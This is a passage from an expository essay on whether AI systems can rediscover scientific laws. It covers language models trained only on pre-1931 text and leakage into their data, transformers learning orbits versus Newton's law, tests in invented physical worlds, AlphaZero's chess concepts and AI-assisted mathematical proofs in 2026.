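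More old text will help only up to a point. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A corpus ending in 1911 would be smaller. So with present training methods, a model trained only on old text will remain far weaker than the systems whose limits are under debate.

Modern models know more about the past than models trained only on old text, but they also know what came next. In *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent earlier periods, Talkie was better than the modern models it was compared with at assigning high probability to authentic period answers. But when the models had to answer knowledge questions, Talkie scored 22.6 and the modern Kimi K3 scored 94.4. Telling a modern model to ignore everything after 1911 does not solve the problem,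 because such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge, as Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments*.

#### Computer programs for a model from 1930

One encouraging result involves an idea from after the cutoff. Levine and colleagues took models trained on text from before 1931, showed them a few short programs in Python, a programming language that dates from 1991, and asked them to write new ones. With 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved some, and larger models solved more. Every correct answer was a single line or a small change to one of the examples.

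In the best case, Talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write the function that decodes it. It copied the original and changed a plus sign to a minus. Ciphers of this kind are ancient, and the prompt supplied the programming language, so Talkie needed only the idea of undoing an operation. It applied an old idea in a notation that was not in its training data, which is a modest form of the recombination that Copernicus and Lavoisier practised.

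### What a Victorian model makes of a computer

TimeCapsule shows more clearly how a model responds to a word for something outside its corpus. Grigorian and Yaghoobian prompted it with "airplane", "internet" and "computer". For "internet", it wrote about the sea, including the phrase "and the sea is its great enemy". For "computer", it described an enlarged right lung filled with pus.

Grigorian and Yaghoobian think this answer follows from the texts of the time, in which computation appeared mainly in insurance tables and medical statistics. In their account, "computer" led the model from calculation to statistics, then to the vital statistics of births and deaths, and finally to diseased lungs. On this reading, the model had no concept of an electronic machine and built a substitute from the concepts it had.

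If they are right, this is an example of the third step of the data-limit argument, in which a learner forces something new into its existing concepts. But the chain of associations is their interpretation of the output, and a more mundane explanation also fits. TimeCapsule is a small model, and about 7% of its training documents are medical, so it may just have drifted into medical prose.

The word "computer" also had a meaning before electronics. Wilkowski (2026) notes in *Jak zbudować historyczny model językowy odporny na anachronizmy?* that a model limited to knowledge from before 1914 should answer that a computer is a person who does calculations. Charles Babbage had also designed a programmable calculating machine in the 1830s, and Ada Lovelace had published a long account of it in 1843. TimeCapsule missed a concept that writers of its period already had, so its answer is poor evidence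 about concepts they lacked.

The test was also unfair, because nobody in 1875 could have worked out what an electronic computer is from the name alone. A prompt that described what the machine does, without naming it, would have given the model something to reason about.

### Pre-Copernican astronomy

Heliocentrism, the view that the earth goes round the sun, is a better test in one respect, because it rearranges things earlier astronomers already discussed, such as planets and circular motions, and doesn't require a model to come up with a new kind of object. De Bernardis (2026), in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, trained a 110-million-parameter model on 2,851 general texts with passages on modern astronomy removed. He then trained it further on works by Ptolemy, Aristotle, Sacrobosco and other writers who put the earth at the centre, with references to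 heliocentrism removed.

De Bernardis wrote 112 openings for the model to continue, such as "When Mars, Jupiter, or Saturn seem to reverse their course for a time". He collected 15 continuations of each, and another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled the results. The astronomical training had little of the effect one would expect:

| Continuations that … | Before astronomical training | After |
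|---|---|---|
| mention that the earth moves | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| clearly put the earth at the centre | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| take no clear position | 41.0% | 54.8% |

In one continuation the model wrote that "the whole earth moves on its axis, and revolves naturally about one center". The judge labelled this heliocentric, although an earth that turns on its axis can still be at the centre of the universe. The surrounding sentences made little sense, and about 94% of the output was only partly coherent.

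De Bernardis argues that if the filter worked, the model must have produced these statements by recombining the remaining text. But the table makes copying look more likely, because the model mentioned the earth's motion more often before it was trained on any ancient astronomy.

 The general texts included fairly recent books, and a filter that looks for keywords can easily miss a passing remark about the turning earth.

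De Bernardis also gave the astronomical texts to Qwen2.5-7B, a modern model that already knew the solar system well, and compared its continuations before and after. The share that explained things in a premodern way, with celestial spheres and epicycles, rose from about 31% to 65%. The share that put the earth at the centre rose from 8% to 16%. Almost all of the earth-centred answers came in premodern style, so

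P(earth-centred) ≈ P(premodern style) × P(earth-centred, given premodern style)

The last factor hardly changed, from 24.3% to 23.5%. De Bernardis concludes that the training mainly changed how often the model wrote like a medieval astronomer, and that this led to the extra earth-centred answers.

His conclusion holds for the earth-centred answers but less well for the heliocentric ones. Among answers in the premodern style, the heliocentric share fell from 12.7% to 2.2%, mostly because more answers took no position. The training therefore changed some of the cosmology as well as the style. This matters for rediscovery tests because a model can write in a period's style without reasoning from that period's assumptions, and a model that had already learned the answer may still retain it after such training.

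### Leakage

Levine and colleagues describe historical models as "contamination-free by construction", but this was hard to achieve with their own model, Talkie. When they asked who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several New Deal laws, some with the wrong dates. The 13-billion-parameter version also contains some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later knowledge can enter through documents with the wrong date, or through introductions and footnotes that editors added to old books. Modern AI transcription would be more accurate than older software, but Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserts modern facts.

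For the most thorough check, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines and used 1,744 of them to test what each model could recall. When an answer had to give the right year, the historical models recalled at most 0.1% of the events after their cutoffs. When some correct detail was enough, they recalled at most 0.9%.

These low figures may understate the leakage, because the models also recall little of what they were supposed to learn. Under the looser standard, one version of TypewriterLM recalled 20.3% of the events before its cutoff and 0.6% of the 1,168 events after it. If it recalls leaked events as often as legitimate ones, then about 0.6/20.3, or 3%, of the later events are in its training data, which is about 35 events. This estimate could be too high, because some of the correct details may have been lucky guesses, or too low, because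 leaked events probably appear in fewer documents and are harder to recall.

Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to the way a library catalogue dated long-running series. TypewriterLM had learned that Czechoslovakia was founded in 1918, and an earlier version had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In both cases, the catalogue dated the whole series by its first volume, so later volumes of a mining yearbook begun in 1882 and a congressional journal begun in 1789 were treated as old text. The same mistake with a physics journal founded in the nineteenth century could give a model the theory it is supposed to discover, and a test based on general history might not detect the leak.

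Another common check for leakage measures how much worse a model predicts descriptions of events after its cutoff. Talkie and TypewriterLM both do worse on later events, as expected. However, *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840, found that the decline is gradual and begins before the cutoff. The decline also occurs in models without that cutoff, including one trained on a collection that contains the test text. It is therefore weak evidence that no later text leaked into the training data.

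Leakage can also happen after the main training, when developers teach a model to answer questions. According to Luo and colleagues, Hla used answers that modern language models had written freely. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge Talkie's answers, and an earlier version of Talkie began answering in lists, a modern style. Luo and colleagues restricted TypewriterLM's example answers to words from a passage written before 1914, plus a few function words such as "the". Claude still wrote many of the questions, so some modern influence remained.

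### A test that could separate the explanations

A failed rediscovery can mean that the model had too little text, that the model was too small, or that the concept could not be derived from the text. Only the third explanation would support the data-limit argument. Before running the rediscovery test, researchers could give the model an ordinary physics exam from its own period, with problems not in its training data. If the model fails, it has not learned that physics, and they should not expect it to come up with a replacement.

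A better control would train two models that differ only in whether their training text includes a short statement of the missing concept, the equivalence principle. Examiners could then ask both for a theory of gravity. If only the model with the statement succeeds, the other failed because it lacked the concept. If both fail, they are probably too weak to use it. Hla's prompt about the lift resembles the first half of this experiment, and its failure suggests that the model was weak.

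Examiners could also vary the size of the model and the amount of text separately. If scores on period physics kept rising while the models still rediscovered nothing, the case for a limit would be stronger. The shortage of old text makes this difficult, but developers could add automatically generated algebra and calculus exercises, which would improve a model's mathematics without revealing any later physics.

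Yakura and colleagues point out that no available comparison model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff. A series of models could come close to providing that comparison if each trained on the same kinds of sources and the same amount of text, with cutoffs of, say, 1880, 1895, 1906 and 1911. The series would also help expose leakage. A real rediscovery should become easier as the work it builds on is published, whereas a misdated textbook could help a model with a cutoff of 1880 as much as one with a cutoff of 1911. If a model succeeds, its builders should search the training text for passages close to its answer and retrain the model without them.

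Disguising the problem for a modern model is cheaper than training a model only on old text, but it cannot replace a real cutoff. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a modern model picked out relativity every time, even after the experimenters had renamed every quantity, because the algebra was still recognizable.

Writing the prompts is also difficult, because anyone who knows the answer knows which observations to mention. People who don't know which discovery is being tested could choose the observations instead, or examiners could use everything that physicists of the time listed as unexplained. Examiners should also include false leads, such as N-rays, a new kind of radiation that the French physicist René Blondlot reported in 1903 and that turned out not to exist. A model that proposes a revolution in physics for every puzzle will sometimes be right, and examiners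 can detect this habit only by testing the model on false leads.

The examiners' judgement needs a check too. When Grigorian and Yaghoobian asked two literary scholars to tell genuine Victorian passages from TimeCapsule's imitations, the scholars misjudged the genuine passages 45% of the time. Physicists who already know about photons may be just as unreliable when they read a vague sentence about pulses of light, especially one picked from hundreds of worse answers. The examiners should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance and score every attempt without knowing which model produced it.

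They should also ask the model for consequences it has not seen. A model that has understood the photoelectric effect can predict how the electrons' energy changes with the colour of the light. One that has reached general relativity can calculate the extra advance of Mercury's perihelion and how far the sun bends starlight.

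## Learning known laws from simulated or disguised data

When a model trained on old text fails to rediscover a theory, the text may have lacked information the model needed. Simulations remove much of that doubt. For example, researchers can generate planetary positions from Newton's law of gravity, train a network on them and check whether it learns the law. If the positions determine the law and the network doesn't learn it, the cause must be the network's inductive bias or its search.

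### What Newton added to Kepler

Kepler worked out three laws from Tycho Brahe's observations. Each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. The line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The square of the planet's period T is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the sun. Astronomers could use these laws to predict where a planet would be, but the laws do not involve forces or masses. Newton's law of 1687 does:

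F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Together with Newton's laws of motion, this law implies Kepler's laws and also predicts things that they cannot. For example, it implies that if the sun suddenly lost half its mass, a planet on a circular orbit would escape, because its speed would exactly equal the new escape speed. A network that has learned only to continue orbits therefore does not yet have a world model of gravity.

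For circular orbits, the inverse-square part of Newton's law of gravitation follows from Kepler's third law. A planet at distance r with orbital period T moves at speed 2πr/T, so its acceleration towards the sun is 4π²r/T². By Kepler's third law, T² = k·r³ for some constant k, so the acceleration equals 4π²/(k·r²). A learner could therefore derive this part of the law from orbital data, but it would have to think of acceleration.

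Finding a law is much easier when the data already contain the right quantities. *Unsupervised Symbolic Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a program that received only the orbital periods and average distances from the Sun of 13 planets and dwarf planets, and found that the square of the period divided by the cube of the distance was the same for all of them. Kepler had a much harder problem because he first had to work out the distances from Tycho's records of directions in the sky.

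### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law. They simulated ten million solar systems and recorded the planets' positions at weekly or six-monthly intervals. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each next position. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stayed where it was.

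The team then fine-tuned the network, which means they trained it further on a small new dataset. The dataset gave the true gravitational force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, and the network predicted the force at the other points poorly.

To find out what law the network's answers implied, the team fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then used a program that searches for a formula to fit its predictions. Five samples of the predictions gave five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One of them, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), depends on the planet's mass m₁ but not on its distance from the sun. As a control, the team ran the same search on predictions from a very simple method, which had the true masses, positions and velocities and based each prediction on the two most similar known cases. The search then recovered Newton's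 law from all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples were drawn at random from the predictions of one fine-tuned network. If those predictions follow no short formula, the search will return whatever formula happens to fit each sample best. So the five formulas are good evidence that the network had no simple law of force, but weaker evidence that it had several.

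Missing information about mass is unlikely to be the main reason for the failure. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so positions alone do not determine the force on it. The team partly allowed for this by including two true forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion around each other reveals both masses. That network's predictions still gave a wrong formula, in which the force shrinks exponentially with distance.

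### The inductive-bias probe

Poor force predictions show only that the network failed at one task, so Vafa and colleagues also developed a general test. Their "inductive-bias probe" measures whether a network generalises as a given world model would.

A simple case is a counter that moves along a row of five squares. A network trained on lists of moves learns to predict which move comes next. Starting from square 1, "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both leave the counter on square 2. A network whose inductive bias follows the squares should treat the two lists alike in any new task that depends on where the counter is. The probe checks this in five steps:

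1. Choose a world model and list the states it distinguishes, in this case the five squares.
2. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and make 100 training examples in which every list of moves has the label of its final square.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these examples and record the labels it gives to new lists.
4. Repeat with fresh random labels until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
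5. Measure how often two lists with the same final square receive the same label, and how often two lists with different final squares receive different labels.

The probe does not count correct answers, because there may be several ways to extend a small set of random labels to other lists that are all consistent with the world model. The probe needs both measurements in the last step because a network that gave every list the same label would score perfectly on pairs with the same final square.

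For orbits, the states are masses, velocities and relative positions, and the labels are numbers calculated from them. The team compared the fine-tuned copies with a simple model that could see the states directly. The copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

The team also tested networks on Othello, in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. It gave the networks only the lists of moves. In this table, a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative guess. The recurrent network is an older design that processes one move at a time and keeps a running summary.

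| Network and task | Top prediction is a legal move | Same state, same label | Different states, different labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, five squares | 100% | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, five squares | 100% | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Transformer, Othello | 99.9% | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer with no training on Othello games | – | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The transformer nearly always chose legal Othello moves, but training on games did not improve its scores on the probe, probably because predicting moves does not require the whole board. Two different boards can allow the same next moves, and the network was worse at telling such boards apart (0.46) than boards with different legal moves (0.63). A network fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often got some discs wrong but produced a board with the correct set of legal moves.

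However, the probe misses some of what the transformer learned. After training on Othello games, the transformer was fine-tuned to tell which colour had more discs and reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a transformer trained from scratch. It had evidently learned a lot about the board from playing legal moves. Across the types of network, better probe scores correlated with better results on new tasks of this kind, but the correlation ranged from 0.46 to 0.97.

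### Whether fine-tuning erased the law

Fine-tuning changes the network it is supposed to test. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that this is why the force law seemed to be missing. They repeated the orbit experiment without changing the trained network. They used linear probing, which meant looking for a fixed weighted sum of the network's internal numbers that matched the gravitational force.

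On 50 sets of orbits outside the range of the training data, the weighted sum had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. A weighted sum of the raw positions had a correlation of only 0.45, so much of the accuracy came from the network's processing. After full fine-tuning, the correlation between the network's own predictions and the true force was 0.05. Fine-tuning had weakened the network's internal record of speed and distance. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuning examples, which allowed the network to use shortcuts because the star always had the same mass.

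That explanation fits the test on our solar system. It fits the formula search less well, because Vafa and colleagues describe sampling stars of many different masses for that experiment. The force inside the unchanged network was also off by about 25% on average. A formula fitted to it contained the correct 1/r² term plus a leftover term that depended on distance and the star's mass.

The two groups also measured different things. A physicist who has the concept of force can apply it to a new problem after seeing a few examples. Internò and colleagues found that the network contained much of the information needed to calculate force, but Vafa and colleagues found that it did not use that information when learning a new task. Hidden information helps scientific discovery only if someone can extract it, and the linear probe worked because the researchers already knew to look for force.

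### Three changes that lead from Kepler to Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the transformer's failure to three causes in its design. They simplified the problem to a single planet orbiting a fixed sun, then changed the design one step at a time.

#### How the network represents positions

Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin like a word in a language model. Each bin had its own list of 768 numbers, which started out random, so the network had to learn the layout of space from the data, including the fact that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501.

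Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned the layout only roughly. The best weighted sum of a bin's numbers accounted for 86% of the variation in its true position. When they plotted a circular orbit using the network's learned positions, it broke up into four fuzzy clouds. A network that places planets this inaccurately cannot calculate distances well, and so cannot calculate a force that depends on distance.

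More data improves the map, but finer bins require more of it. In small experiments with oscillating points, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. It is simpler to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby points are close together from the start.

#### How well it tolerates its own errors

Using ordinary numbers let small errors build up, because the network has to use its own earlier predictions as input to predict a long orbit. In these experiments, predicted planets often fell into the sun or flew away. Bins had prevented some of this buildup by forcing every prediction to one of a fixed set of positions, which may be why Vafa and colleagues found that bins worked better.

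Liu and colleagues solved the problem by adding random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the correct next position as the target. This taught the network to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins for every amount of training data they tried.

The network now predicted orbits accurately, apparently by fitting an ellipse to all the past positions, as Kepler did, and continuing along it. When the network was given up to 100 earlier positions, linear probing recovered the ellipse's length, its width and the direction of its long axis almost perfectly.

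#### How far back it can look

In Newton's theory, two recent positions are enough to predict the next one if they are close together in time. The planet would continue in a straight line if gravity did not pull it towards the sun, so

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

For example, take a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where G times the sun's mass is also 1, with a time step of 0.2. If it is now at (1, 0), it was at (0.980, −0.199) one step earlier. Without gravity, its next position would be (1.020, 0.199). Gravity accelerates it by 1 unit towards the sun, which lowers the first coordinate by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04 and gives (0.980, 0.199), the correct position to three decimal places.

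A network that sees only two positions cannot fit an ellipse to a long stretch of orbit, so it has to calculate something like the acceleration. Liu and colleagues found that it did. This table shows how well a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers matched each quantity, with 1 as a perfect match:

| | 100 positions visible | 2 positions visible |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and direction of the ellipse | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
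| Gravitational force | about 0.9 | 0.999 |
| Prediction far ahead | More accurate | Less accurate |

This is strong evidence that the network's design, more than the amount of data, determined which description of the orbits it learned. But the network that worked in Kepler's way predicted better (last row), because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing between the two networks by accuracy would have rejected the one that had found the force. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this.

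The experiment was also easier than Newton's problem. The sun always had the same mass, so the network never had to discover how force depends on mass. And Liu and colleagues showed it two positions because they knew that Newton's equation needs exactly two. A researcher facing an unknown law might guess that the immediate past matters most, as it does in much of physics, but would not know how much of the past to include.

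A stronger inductive bias can make a physical law easier to recover. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026), a review, notes that a network can make the law of gravity recoverable if its design represents separate bodies and the forces between each pair. It also warns that imposing known physics too rigidly can hide the effect scientists hope to find.

### Sun-centred angles from Earth-based ones

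An earlier experiment is often cited as a case of a neural network rediscovering Copernicus's heliocentric model. In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018) built SciNet, a small network that compresses its observations into a few numbers and answers questions using only those numbers.

SciNet received the directions of Mars and the sun as seen from the earth and had to predict both directions in later weeks. The training data came from 3,665 simulated weekly observations spanning Copernicus's lifetime. SciNet could store only two numbers, and each week it could update them only by adding a constant to each.

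Requiring SciNet's two numbers to change by the same amount every week nearly determines the answer. Seen from the earth, Mars's direction does not change this steadily, because Mars sometimes appears to stop and move backwards. Seen from the sun, the earth advances by about 6.9 degrees a week and Mars by about 3.7, provided that both move steadily in circles, as they did in the simulation. SciNet's two numbers were combinations of these sun-centred angles, even though it had received only angles measured from the earth.

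SciNet therefore built useful quantities that were not in its input, but the result does not favour Copernicus's Sun-centred model over Ptolemy's Earth-centred one. An Earth-centred model can reproduce the same motion by letting Mars move on a small circle whose centre moves on a large circle around the Earth. If all the motions are steady, the two circles turn at the same rates as the two Sun-centred angles, so SciNet's numbers fit either model. The researchers supplied the interpretation.

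*Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024), which extends this work, notes that SciNet also needs the hidden quantities to change uniformly with time. Real planets speed up as they approach the sun, as Kepler's second law describes, so even the correct angles would violate this requirement.

### Planets disguised as circuit data

Large language models' training data includes text about Kepler, so giving them planetary data would mostly test their memory. In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, the computer scientist Pavel Panchekha tried to avoid this by disguising the data. He simulated 30 years of motion for two planets similar to Earth and Mars, and recorded where the sun, the outer planet and a pole star would appear in the inner planet's sky. He gave ChatGPT Pro about 15,000 of these observations, rounded to a thousandth of a degree. He told it that they were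 measurements from a "nanocircuit" experiment and that the underlying model was extremely simple and almost geometrical.

ChatGPT worked for 67 minutes. It found the main periods in the data, tried adding more and more cycles, much as ancient astronomers added epicycles, and eventually tried the sum of two circular motions. Panchekha regards this sum as a Sun-centred model but, as with SciNet, it also describes an epicycle and could equally count as Ptolemy's model. ChatGPT never tried ellipses for the planets, and its final report contained little about the simulated Mars.

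Panchekha's data were precise enough to rule out circular orbits. Kepler abandoned his best circular model of Mars because some of its predictions were off by 8 arcminutes, which is more than a hundred times the rounding in Panchekha's data. Kepler also worked out distances by comparing observations one Martian year apart, when Mars is back at the same place but the earth is not. ChatGPT noticed a cycle of 2.1 years, which Panchekha thinks brought it very close to this idea. But 2.1 years is about how often the earth overtakes Mars, and Mars takes 1.9 years to orbit the sun, so ChatGPT may not have been so close.

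Panchekha then told ChatGPT that the correct answer was a spherical transformation of the sum of two ellipses. After another 41 minutes, it judged that the data supported this answer better than its own, though it could not reconstruct the transformation. The model may have recognised a good answer that it had failed to find, or it may just have deferred to Panchekha.

This was a single run of one model, so it is weak evidence of how often such attempts succeed. The disguise also removed information that Kepler had, since he knew that his numbers were directions on a sphere, that the objects were planets and that Copernicus had put the sun at the centre. Panchekha concedes that hiding the spherical measurements may have made the problem too hard.

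### Reasoning in invented physics

Another way to keep a model from using remembered answers is to change the laws. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, gave three leading models of mid-2026 ten to twelve everyday observations from each of three worlds:

- In one world, a push determines an object's speed instead of its acceleration, so F = mv replaces F = ma. A block moves at full speed as soon as someone pulls it and stops as soon as they let go.
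- Another follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavier things fall faster and each substance moves towards its natural place.
- In "Decay World", every directly measurable quantity falls by 1% a second, whether it is the swing of a pendulum, the temperature of a cup or the spin of a top.

The models had to work out the rules, restate them precisely, predict new cases and review their own work. They were not allowed to use modern physics terms such as "energy" or "inertia". To pass a trial, a model had to succeed at the first three stages, and in the first two worlds its rules also had to be well organised.

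| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle's mechanics | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

Many of the errors came from applying real physics. In the F = mv world, Gemini brought back F = ma in four of its five trials. In the Aristotelian world, Gemini introduced Newtonian ideas in most trials, and Claude described objects as "denser", a concept the rules excluded.

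In Decay World, all 60 of the models' numerical predictions had the right direction, but 23 had the wrong size. Most often, this was because a model described the new rule in words but then calculated with the old physics, applying the decay to energy, which the rule doesn't mention. For example, a spring's 10 cm swing should shrink by 1% a second, to 3.7 cm after 100 seconds. If its energy decays by 1% a second instead, the swing is still 6.1 cm, because energy depends on the square of the swing.

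The results clearly support the fourth step of the data-limit argument, that training inclines a learner towards accepted views, but they also show that models can sometimes overcome this inclination. GPT-5.5 worked out the rules and predictions of the F = mv world correctly in all five trials, and failed three of them only because its rules were repetitive or badly organised. The three models would have passed 9 of the 15 trials in that world if organisation had not counted.

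The zero for Decay World probably exaggerates the models' weakness. One wrong prediction out of five was enough to fail a trial, and the rule does not fit easily with the ordinary gravity that Zhang kept. An orbiting body speeds up as its orbit shrinks, but the rule implies that every measurable quantity should decrease. It is more worrying that the models usually failed to notice their own errors, since a scientist needs to notice when a theory is wrong. In each world, when a trial contained an error, the model's review of its own work reported no error at least two thirds of the time.

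### Research problems without their solutions

AInstein, a test for language models, automatically removes the solution from a published research abstract and asks a model to solve the remaining problem from memory. Its creators originally described it as a way to turn landmark discoveries into puzzles without their usual terminology. The full study, *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025), used 1,214 machine-learning papers instead, so its results concern recent technical problems rather than historic changes of theory.

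Another language model judged that the best model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, produced a workable solution to more than 70% of the problems. Its solution matched the published one at most 19% of the time, which Mishra and colleagues take as a sign that the model was solving problems and not recalling the papers. Twenty AI researchers also compared the models' solutions with the published ones, without knowing which was which. When they had a preference about which better solved the problem, they chose the model's solution 73.5% of the time.

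These figures are less impressive than they look because nobody implemented the proposed solutions. The researchers agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance, and changing the judging model raised the success rate from 74% to 84%. A low match rate is also hard to interpret, since most engineering problems have several good solutions.

The failures are more informative about how the models search. One paper had sped up AI agents by borrowing speculative execution, a technique in which a computer chip starts work it may not need. The models instead suggested storing earlier results and making the software more efficient. Mishra and colleagues conclude that language models handle familiar methods well but struggle to transfer ideas between fields. Their evidence is thin, resting mainly on a few examples. Still, speculative execution is a standard topic in computing,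 so the models had almost certainly seen it in training but did not connect it with the problem.

### Other tests of law discovery

Language models have also struggled in other invented worlds. They had to choose their own experiments in these worlds, so a failure may have more than one cause. In *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann and Smith, May 2026), the strongest of eleven models passed only half of 22 simulated worlds and consistently failed those with hidden structure, such as invisible particles. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, did not tell the models what to investigate. The models left some anomalies uninvestigated and only partly identified the altered laws.

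Tests with real laws need a different safeguard. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses 118 problems from published research and first checks whether each of 14 models can give the published formula without seeing any data. If a model can, its success on that problem may be recall rather than discovery.

### Data, bias and search

Missing data explains only a small part of these failures. In Vafa's main experiment, a planet's mass was hard to infer from its orbit, and the disguise in Panchekha's test hid facts that Kepler had known. But Liu and colleagues got a network to learn either ellipses or forces from the same kind of orbits by changing how much of the past it saw, so the difference came from the network's bias. Bias also explains why models applied F = ma to a world that did not follow it. The best candidates for a failure of search are the two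 cases in which the idea the models missed was certainly or almost certainly familiar to them: ellipses for ChatGPT and speculative execution for the models in AInstein.

A learner can still build a concept that its data do not state. Liu's network received only positions, yet it developed an internal quantity that matched gravitational force almost exactly. SciNet likewise computed angles that nobody had given it. In both experiments, though, people used their knowledge of the law to choose the restriction that led to the concept and to recognise the concept when it appeared. If the law were unknown, they would need another reason to choose the network that finds the force over the one that predicts the orbits better.

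## Mathematics and games, where a system can make its own data

In chess and mathematics, people can recognise a good answer without knowing it beforehand. The rules of chess settle who has won a game, and a program can check whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. A system can therefore make its own attempts, have a program mark them, and learn from the marks for as long as it has computing power. The first step of the data-limit argument is that a system has only its training data to go on, which hardly restricts a system that can keep producing more.

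The rules also determine the answers, so the remaining questions are whether a learner can build the concepts it needs and whether it can find the answer among all the possibilities.

### What AlphaZero taught grandmasters

Google DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero started in 2017 with the rules of the game and random moves. It played about 44 million games against itself, training its network to predict the winner and the moves its look-ahead search favoured. It became far stronger than any human player without using any human games.

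Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero's network for chess ideas that people lacked. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal numbers. To find one, they took a position where AlphaZero rated one line of play above another, and searched for a direction along which positions in the better line scored higher than those in the other. They looked for a direction that used as few of the internal numbers as possible.

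Many such directions are useless or already familiar to players, so the team filtered them for novelty and teachability. A concept counted as new if patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reproduce it better than patterns from human games. It counted as teachable if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could train on positions that illustrated it and then do better on other positions of the same kind.

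Four top grandmasters tried some of the remaining positions, studied the lines AlphaZero preferred, and then tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four improved. The sample was small and practice may explain part of the gain, but the result suggests that AlphaZero had learned something useful that strong players did not already know.

If "data" means what people have written, this is a problem for the third step of the data-limit argument, because no chess book contained these ideas. They were implicit in the rules, and AlphaZero found them by computing, much as a learner can extract new structure from a fixed dataset. But AlphaZero did not have to replace the framework of chess, since the pieces, legal moves and checkmate stayed the same. Its concepts also had no names, so people had to search the network for them.

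### What AI proved in 2026

Mathematics is a harder test than chess because mathematicians can define new objects as they go. A system can still get automatic feedback by writing its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof trained this way in 2024, learning from the proofs that Lean accepted. By late 2026, AI systems had settled some of the best-known open problems in the field:

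- On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős made in 1946.
- In late October, OpenAI and Anthropic each released an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about which problems are hard for computers.
- On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude.
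- On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page solution to the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space keeps some smaller closed subspace within itself. Claude constructed one that does not, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras explains in "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?" (December 2026).

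Computers checked proofs of the last three results, while mathematicians checked the first. Lean confirms that each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results. As Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, people still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one they care about. The computer scientist Stefan Szeider did this for OpenAI's algorithm. He reports in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the Lean statement expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound than OpenAI's paper gives.

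A checker cannot detect whether a proof contains a new idea. For the Erdős conjecture and the Exponential Time Hypothesis, mathematicians have explained the proofs in enough detail to trace where the ideas came from.

### Points at distance one

Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2n. He found that a grid gives more pairs if one shrinks it until a longer distance between its points equals 1. On a grid with spacing 1, a point far from the edges has 8 others at distance √5, a knight's move away, because 5 = 1² + 2². It has 16 at distance √65, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², which gives about 8n pairs.

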